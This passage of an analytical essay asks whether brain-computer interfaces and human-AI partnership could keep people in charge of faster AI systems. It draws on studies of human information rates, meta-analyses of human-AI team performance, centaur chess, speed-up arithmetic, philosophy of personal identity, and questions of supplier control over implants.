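Typists depend on this predictability, and slow down sharply when they have to copy random letters.

Musk could reply that the typist's fingers limit her speed, so Zheng and Meister also looked at tasks that separate taking in information from moving. In blindfolded speedcubing, a competitor studies a scrambled Rubik's cube, puts on a blindfold and solves it from memory. The cube has about $2^{65}$ possible arrangements, so identifying one takes about 65 bits. A record holder took in the arrangement in some 5.5 seconds, or 11.8 bits a second, while hardly using his fingers. A champion who memorised the order of a deck of cards took in about 18 bits a second.

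Zheng and Meister call the feeling of a much faster inner life the "Musk illusion". A person could do any of about a thousand things in the next second, which makes it feel as if she could do them all at once, but she has to do them one after another. They predict that Musk's brain would communicate with a computer at about 10 bits a second, and suggest that he could use a telephone instead of an implant. Neuralink's record fits the prediction so far, since it lies within the 10 to 12 bits a second that they list for the best performance in laboratory movement tasks.

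They also doubt that most paralysed people need an implant, because most can still speak. Scientific American's *Brain implant allows people who are paralyzed to type using their thoughts* reports that the faster of the two participants in the typing study could speak. But dictation isn't an option for someone like the man in the Davis study.

### Disputes about the estimate

The figure of about 10 bits a second covers a wide range of estimates. Zheng and Meister's table runs from 5 bits a second for memorising binary digits to as many as 50 for recognising objects. It gives 39 for speech, but if one counts a bit per character, as they do for typing, a speaker at 160 words a minute produces only 13. The estimate therefore depends heavily on how one allows for predictability. *The restless brain* cites estimates for conscious awareness of up to 100 bits a second. These differences are small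 for Zheng and Meister, who want to explain a hundred-million-fold gap between the senses and behaviour. They matter more for Musk's plans, since rising from 10 to 100 bits a second would be a big improvement, though still a factor of 10,000 short of a megabit.

Another objection is that the estimate leaves out most of what the brain does to control the body. In *The Speed of Human Thought, and Its Implications for Brain-Computer Interfaces*, Matt Angle accepts that people stay below 50 bits a second across many tasks, but his company, Paradromics, puts the information needed to coordinate the joints at 465 bits a second. Paradromics makes implants and so has an interest in the answer, but the point is reasonable. A short command is enough to have a robot arm fetch a drink, but moving the arm as naturally as one's own requires a signal that carries much more information. This supports building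 better prostheses, but it gives no reason to think that people can make decisions any faster.

The objection that would help Musk most is that nobody has measured thought except through a body. Jiang (2026), in *More Electrodes, Faster Minds*, agrees that a faster inner stream of plans or meanings could exist and calls its size an open question, but he doubts that more electrodes would make it accessible. He distinguishes between what a device records, what a decoder can recognise, and what the person chooses to express. A decoder might pick up a word the person considered and rejected, or an emotion she would rather hide. Such signals give a computer more information about her, but they become communication only when she confirms them, which takes time.

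Software can let a user do more with each confirmation. If a program predicts a ten-word sentence, she can approve it with one bit. Neuralink has tested something similar with Grok, an AI model from another of Musk's companies. A man with ALS can silently say "Hey Neuralink" and describe a task, and Grok then takes control of his computer and carries it out, according to *Neuralink подключила ИИ-агента Grok к нейроинтерфейсу для управления компьютером силой мысли* (2026). He gets much more done per word, but people who can speak get the same benefit from a voice assistant, and in both cases the program decides the details.

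Keeping up with AI would also require faster input to the brain. Jiang thinks stimulation might speed up learning, but he doubts that anyone could upload a skill such as playing the piano, because that skill depends on the player's hands, muscles and years of correcting mistakes. Text might be easier, but even if an implant let people read ten times as fast, it would still take about 30,000 readers to follow everything that Anthropic's 30,000 agents could write.

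## Whether merging would keep people in charge

Suppose engineers could give anybody a safe, fast link between their brain and an AI system. The strongest claim for merging is that the system could not then leave people behind, because they would be part of it. Whatever made it cleverer would make them cleverer too, and nobody would have to supervise it from outside. Its speed and opacity would not matter much either, since people's own brains are also opaque to them. A woman who recognises a friend in a crowd doesn't know how her visual cortex did it, but she doesn't feel ruled by it.

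People could be part of a merged system without having any say in what it does, just as a passenger travels as fast as the plane without steering it. To stay in charge, they would have to influence the system's decisions. Looser kinds of merging already exist, so researchers can measure how much influence people have in those.

### Danaher on enhancement and partnership

Danaher considered these two remedies because they might help people governed by algorithms to understand decisions without relying on experts. He used "enhancement" to mean drugs, implants and other biomedical means of improving people's ability to acquire knowledge. Someone who could take in more information, remember more of it and control emotions that distort her judgment could follow more of the decisions that affect her. If everyone had access to such means, no group could claim power on the grounds that it knew more.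 Enhancement might also reduce officials' unconscious biases, which would weaken Zarsky's case for replacing officials with programs.

His main objection uses the philosopher Nicholas Agar's distinction between modest enhancement, which takes people up to or slightly beyond the present limits of human ability, and radical enhancement, which takes them far past those limits. Modest enhancement might let most people follow an argument that only a few specialists can follow now. But even those specialists cannot follow a model with billions of weights, so modest enhancement would narrow the gap between people while barely narrowing the gap between people and algorithms.

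Danaher therefore suggested combining enhancement with a legal limit. The law could restrict governments to algorithms that the most capable people can understand, and enhancement could bring everyone else up to that level. He thought some such combination was the most viable answer, but he was not hopeful. The drugs and implants might come too late, or only the rich might get them. Companies and agencies that profit from opaque systems would resist the limit. People with better memories would still need to be taught how systems such as tax software work.

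The simplest partnership is with a personal AI assistant, which could examine the bank's program and explain what it had done. Danaher objected that companies and governments hold the large datasets, and that most people could not build an assistant and would depend on whoever did. He also feared that people with such assistants would just receive the machines' wisdom and do little to shape their own lives. Physically merging with the machines might avoid that, but he thought it highly speculative. People might have to link their minds to the whole network to understand the algorithms from within, and he doubted that they would remain individuals with their own moral agency.

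### What happens when people and AI work together

Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, combined 106 experiments that had measured people alone, AI alone and the two together. This is close to the direct test of whether a tool still benefits from having a human user. To compare tasks as different as diagnosing patients and writing text, they expressed each result in standard deviations:

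$g \approx \dfrac{\text{average of the pair} - \text{average of the comparison}}{\text{standard deviation}}$

On an exam where scores have a standard deviation of 10 points, a $g$ of −0.23 means the pair scored about 2 points lower.

| Human-AI pairs compared with | Average $g$ |
|---|---|
| People alone | +0.64 |
| The better of the two alone | −0.23 |
| The better of the two, where that was the person | +0.46 |
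| The better of the two, where that was the AI | −0.54 |
| The better of the two, in choosing between set options | −0.27 |
| The better of the two, in creating something | +0.19 |

AI usually helped people, but on average whichever was stronger did better alone than the two did together. The gain in creative tasks is based on only 34 results and could be due to chance, though the difference between creative tasks and decisions probably isn't. Telling people how confident the AI was, or explaining its advice, made no significant difference.

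Two tasks from one of the experiments suggest why relative strength matters so much. The AI was right 73% of the time in both.

| Task | Person alone | AI alone | Together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 55% | 73% | 69% |
| Classifying pictures of birds | 81% | 73% | 90% |

Suppose the person and the AI make mistakes independently, and the person's only job is to choose between them when they disagree. With hotel reviews, exactly one of them is right in about 48% of cases. To reach 69% accuracy overall, people must have chosen correctly in about 60% of those cases, whereas always choosing the AI would have been right in 69% of them. With birds, people must have chosen correctly in about 86% of such cases, compared with 61% if they had always trusted themselves. Vaccaro and colleagues suspect that people who are worse than an AI at a task are also worse at telling when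 it is wrong. If so, people add least on the tasks where AI outperforms them, which are the tasks that prompt the worry about superior machines.

These experiments date from January 2020 to June 2023, and most of them did not use generative AI. Results may also have improved over time, as *Confirmation bias* (2025) points out that the overall loss disappeared when the analysis included only studies from 2022 and 2023.

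Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, repeated the earlier analysis for generative AI with almost entirely new studies. Across 1,955 results from 420 papers, human-AI pairs did better than people alone ($g$ = 0.53). But in the 171 results that allowed a comparison with whichever did better alone, the person or the AI, the pairs did worse ($g$ = −0.35). Without the outliers, the loss shrinks to −0.20, about the same as in the earlier analysis.

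AI agents did nearly all the searching, reading and data extraction for this study. A model from another company rechecked 30 decisions at each stage and found no wrong means, standard deviations or sample sizes. It disagreed with 17% of the decisions about which papers to include after a full reading, in cases where it could not get the full text. Humans checked equally small samples. The study covers only peer-reviewed experiments, so many of the models in it are probably well behind the current best. This lag doesn't make the result more hopeful for people, because in the earlier data pairs lost most where the AI was stronger.

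Better-designed teamwork might help. In the new data, pairs did better when people and AI handled different parts of a task. The researchers compared many features without correcting for the number of comparisons, so this result is tentative. It is consistent with *The Cybernetic Teammate* (2026), a field experiment on product development in which AI mainly improved the ideas, while human judgement remained useful for choosing among them. In *Toward a science of human–AI teaming for decision making*, Gonzalez, Donahue and colleagues (2026) also think the main problem is how to structure the collaboration.

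The structure of a partnership between a person and an AI cannot help if both make the same mistakes. If each is right 80% of the time and their errors are independent, at least one is right in 96% of cases, so someone good at judging their disagreements could be right much more often than either partner alone. If they always fail on the same cases, at least one is right in only 80% of cases, and they never disagree. *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (2026) warns of shared mistakes in research, where people and AI may rely on the same literature and assumptions. Constant use of an assistant could make the problem worse by leading people to think more like it.

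Practice may help too. In *Fostering human learning is crucial for boosting human—AI synergy*, Berger, Burton and colleagues (2025) re-examined the 74 papers behind the 2024 analysis. The typical study gave people one session of about 30 cases, with no practice, and never told them whether they had been right. When people got both explanations and feedback, human-AI pairs tended to outperform the better partner working alone ($g$ of 0.30). When they got explanations but no feedback, the pairs did clearly worse than that partner ($g$ of −0.31). The estimate of 0.30 is based on only 24 results, and the true effect might be zero. None of the experiments had assigned feedback at random.

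In three studies, Berger and colleagues tracked people from one case to the next. When people had useful information about who was right, they learned to agree more with an AI that was better than they were. This is sensible and raises scores, but it also means that practice largely teaches the weaker partner when to defer.

### What happened to the centaurs

Chess offers the longest record of people working with stronger machines. Computers overtook the best players in the late 1990s, but supporters of partnership took heart from later "freestyle" tournaments, in which players could use any help they liked. Human-computer teams were known as centaurs, and in 2005 one made up of two amateurs and three computers beat teams of strong grandmasters (ChessBase, *Dark horse ZackS wins Freestyle Chess Tournament*, 2005).

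Even then, the teams' lead over computers alone was less clear than the popular account suggests. In *Freestyle Chess Versus Computers Alone*, the computer scientist Kenneth Regan used a later program, Stockfish 4, to judge 850 performances by freestyle teams from 2005 to 2008 and 849 by computers on their own. Of the 100 performances that most often matched Stockfish's choice of moves, 85 were by teams. When he ranked the performances by the size of their errors instead, the teams did slightly worse than the computers.

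The human partner in centaur chess usually contributed little chess judgement. According to Marginal Revolution's *“Centaur chess” is now run by computers* (2024), the person mostly decided which program to follow when several disagreed. The programs then became so strong that choosing between them no longer made sense. Later, programs that worked on quite different principles made choosing useful again, but by 2024 another program was making the choice.

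People kept contributing for longer in correspondence chess, where they have days for each move. The new world champion, Leonardo Ljubicic, told The Washington Times (2016) that nobody could achieve a significant result without engines and databases, but players could still gain an advantage through research. ChessBase's *Talking modern correspondence chess* argued that a centaur with years of private opening discoveries was the strongest player in the world, and that even AlphaZero would have struggled to win a game against one.

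*Artificial intelligence and correspondence chess* (2023), by Jon Edwards, a later world champion, describes how such discoveries worked and why they stopped working. In one game, a book and the engines of the time favoured a move that left White a pawn up. Edwards saw that the resulting endgame was a draw because Black could block the dark squares. He found another move that led to a winning endgame, too far ahead for the engines to calculate. Engines based on neural networks closed most such gaps within about two years. In 1996 Edwards had won a strong tournament with nine more wins than losses. He won the world title with two more wins than losses, and one of those wins came from a clerical error. Strong events now regularly end with every game drawn.

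Draws do not prove that people contribute nothing. Chess may be a draw if both sides play well enough, in which case a person could improve a team's play without changing any result. But she could not show that she had helped, and a team that dropped her to save her salary would notice no difference.

*Gwern about centaurs* (avturchin, 2018) reports a 2018 prediction by the writer Gwern that no useful combination of human and machine, or "centaur", would last more than ten years before the human became a liability. A reader replied that one cannot generalise from games with fixed rules and no hidden information to everything people do. Gwern answered that those who had held up centaurs as a model for the economy should not have generalised either. Both have a point, but the ten-year limit does not fit even chess, which shows that a partnership can succeed for a long time and still be temporary.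 Edwards won a game with a prepared human idea in 2017, some twenty years after computers had overtaken the best players.

### The share that people keep

A correspondence player can think for days at no cost to her team. In most competition, time counts. In the earlier example of a ten-hour job, one hour of human work limited the speed of the whole. With $h$ for the share of the original time that goes on human steps, and $k$ for the machine's speed-up on the rest, the formula from that example becomes

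$\text{speed-up} = \dfrac{1}{h + \dfrac{1-h}{k}}$

The table shows how much depends on the human share. In its last row, the machine does the human steps too.

| Human share of the original time | Speed-up if $k$ = 100 | Speed-up if $k$ = 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 9 | 10 |
| 5% | 17 | 20 |
| 1% | 50 | 91 |
| 0.1% | 91 | 500 |
| None | 100 | 1,000 |

To keep even half the machine's pace, people have to reduce their share to

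$h = \dfrac{1}{k-1}$

In a ten-hour job, that leaves a person about six minutes if the machine is 100 times as fast, and 36 seconds if it is 1,000 times as fast. Having the person and the machine work at the same time hardly helps, because the job still takes at least as long as the person's part.

So merging would let people keep up only if it shrank $h$, and some kinds of merging would shrink it much more than others. Suppose the person spends a third of her hour reading and typing and the rest thinking. A perfect brain link would save her 20 minutes and raise the speed-up from 9 to about 13. If people process only about 10 bits a second, the link would save her less. A drug or implant that doubled the speed of everything she does in that hour would raise the speed-up to about 17. None exists, and the next generation of machines would soon outpace it.

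An assistant, whether on a screen or implanted in her brain, can shrink $h$ much further by taking over some of her decisions. This is the easiest method and the one already in use, but the pair gets faster because she delegates and so decides less.

People can sometimes save time without giving up what matters to them. A mathematician who reads the statement of a theorem and leaves the proof to Lean does far less of the work but still decides what gets proved. Someone who spends an hour writing a rule for a thousand similar jobs spends an average of 3.6 seconds on each. Neither needs an implant or has to keep up with the machine step by step. This works as long as people can state in advance what they want, which Wiener's factory owner failed to do.

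### Whether the person would survive

The remaining way to shrink $h$ is to let the machine take over part of the brain's work. The philosopher Susan Schneider argued in *Artificial You* (2019) that someone who did this might not survive. If a person is essentially her living brain, then replacing enough of it kills her, even if whatever remains has her memories. Many supporters of merging instead think that a person is a pattern of information, which could survive in other materials. But enhancement is meant to change the pattern, and they have no agreed way to tell how much change a person can survive. Schneider also thinks nobody yet knows whether a computer chip could take over a conscious part of the brain without ending the consciousness. She recommends caution because these questions are unsettled.

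One reply is that people's minds have always extended beyond their skulls. In *The Extended Mind* (1998), the philosophers Andy Clark and David Chalmers compare two people on their way to a museum. Inga remembers the address, while Otto, who has Alzheimer's disease, looks it up in a notebook he always carries and trusts. Clark and Chalmers argue that the notebook does for Otto what memory does for Inga, so he believed the museum was at that address even before he looked it up. If this is right, a device could become part of someone without replacing them.

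Danaher called the theory too controversial to base a political solution on, and added that taking part in public decisions requires conscious understanding. Someone who divides large numbers with a calculator gets the right answer but does not go through the steps, even if the calculator counts as part of her mind. Otto's notebook is also an easy case for the theory, because he wrote the entries himself. An assistant that supplies opinions he has never considered is more like a trusted friend who does his thinking for him.

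Grumbach (2026), in *Cognitive Assemblages*, accepts that thinking now takes place across people and algorithms. He suggests that autonomy may now mean the ability to keep one's coherence and direction within a network of dependence, rather than self-sufficiency. This standard is reasonable, since nobody was ever self-sufficient, but a merged person could fail it. Grumbach notes that algorithms narrow what people can do by selecting what they see, and someone who sees only selected options may steadily follow a direction she did not choose.

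The other reply to Schneider relies on gradual replacement. In this thought experiment, surgeons replace a woman's neurons one at a time with chips that do exactly the same job. She behaves the same throughout, and nobody can identify a replacement that ended her existence. Chalmers has argued that her consciousness would not fade either, because if it did, she would be badly wrong about her own experience while still thinking clearly. The philosopher Derek Parfit went further and held that strict identity matters less than people suppose, so long as the later person's memories and intentions follow from the earlier one's.

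The lack of a sharp boundary is weak evidence that nothing is lost. A heap of sand removed grain by grain eventually stops being a heap, even though no one can say which grain ended it. Chalmers's argument is stronger, but it covers only chips that do exactly what the neurons did, and such chips would not help anyone keep up with AI. To help, they would have to do something different, which the argument does not cover, or do the same thing faster. Faster chips would still be held back by the remaining neurons. If nine tenths of the brain's work ran 100 times as fast and one tenth ran at the old pace, thought would speed up only about 9 times, at least where each step has to wait for the one before. To make thought even half as fast as the chips, surgeons would have to replace about 99% of the work, and Schneider's doubts are hardest to dismiss when that much is replaced.

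### Who controls the device

A woman's visual cortex doesn't rule her, partly because no company controls it, but a company can update an implant, switch it off or stop supporting it. Rita Leggett, an Australian woman with epilepsy, had an experimental implant that warned her of seizures, and she came to feel that it was part of her. When the manufacturer ran out of money, she had to have it removed against her wishes, as Gilbert, Ienca and Cook recount in *How I became myself after merging with a computer* (2023). If Clark and Chalmers are right that a device can be part of a person's mind, the implant may have been part of hers.

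Few people with pacemakers feel ruled by the manufacturer they depend on, but a pacemaker does not affect what its owner believes or wants. A device that helped her make judgments would also help her judge the device itself, so a fault in it, or a change that suits the supplier, could make her less able to notice the problem. In republican theory, she would be unfree even if the supplier never abused this power, just as a slave with a kind master is unfree, because the supplier could still abuse it.

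Lawmakers could reduce this dependence by giving users the right to refuse updates, switch suppliers and have an independent engineer inspect the software, and by requiring companies to set money aside for long-term support. These rules would make an implant much safer to live with, but a user who refuses every update will fall behind, which defeats the implant's purpose of helping people keep up with AI.

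This also puts pressure on people who don't want an implant. If merged workers earn twice as much, employers will not have to force anyone to get one. Supporters can answer that reading and mobile phones spread the same way, and few people regret it. But learning to read doesn't require an operation, and no company can withdraw the skill. Any advantage over other people also disappears once everyone has an implant. If ten candidates for one job all have the surgery, their average chance of being hired is still one in ten, and each has taken on the risks of surgery.

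As long as implants offer healthy people so little, the pressure to get them will be weak and unequal access won't matter much. Unequal access would matter most if an early advantage let a small group write the rules for everyone else. Phones became cheap within a couple of decades, and implants might too, but that is a long time to wait if AI improves every few months. Looser kinds of merging are already spreading, and they benefit some people more than others. Vaccaro and colleagues found that people recruited through online piecework sites tended to gain less from AI than other participants, although differences between the tasks may explain this.

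### Telling partnership from subordination

Merging is a real alternative to subordination when the person contributes something the machine lacks, as the people who knew birds well did. Such partnerships are worth having, and in many jobs they may last for years. But when the machine is better at the whole task, including judging when its own answers are unreliable, a closer link lets the person see its decisions more clearly without putting her in charge of them. Neither Musk's faster connection nor the shared goals Altman hoped for would change that, although shared goals would make the arrangement much more pleasant.

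The wearer could find it hard to tell the two conditions apart. A suggestion that arrives as a thought may feel like her own idea, so she would have less reason to check it than a radiologist has to check a label on a screen. But outsiders could, with her consent, make the device give some wrong suggestions, much as a bank can plant errors to test its loan officers. If she rejected most of them, she would still be using some judgement of her own. They could also switch the device off for a week to see whether she still held the same opinions and could still do without it. If she accepted every planted error and could not do without the device for the week, she would be subordinate to it, or to the company that maintains it, even if it felt like part of her.
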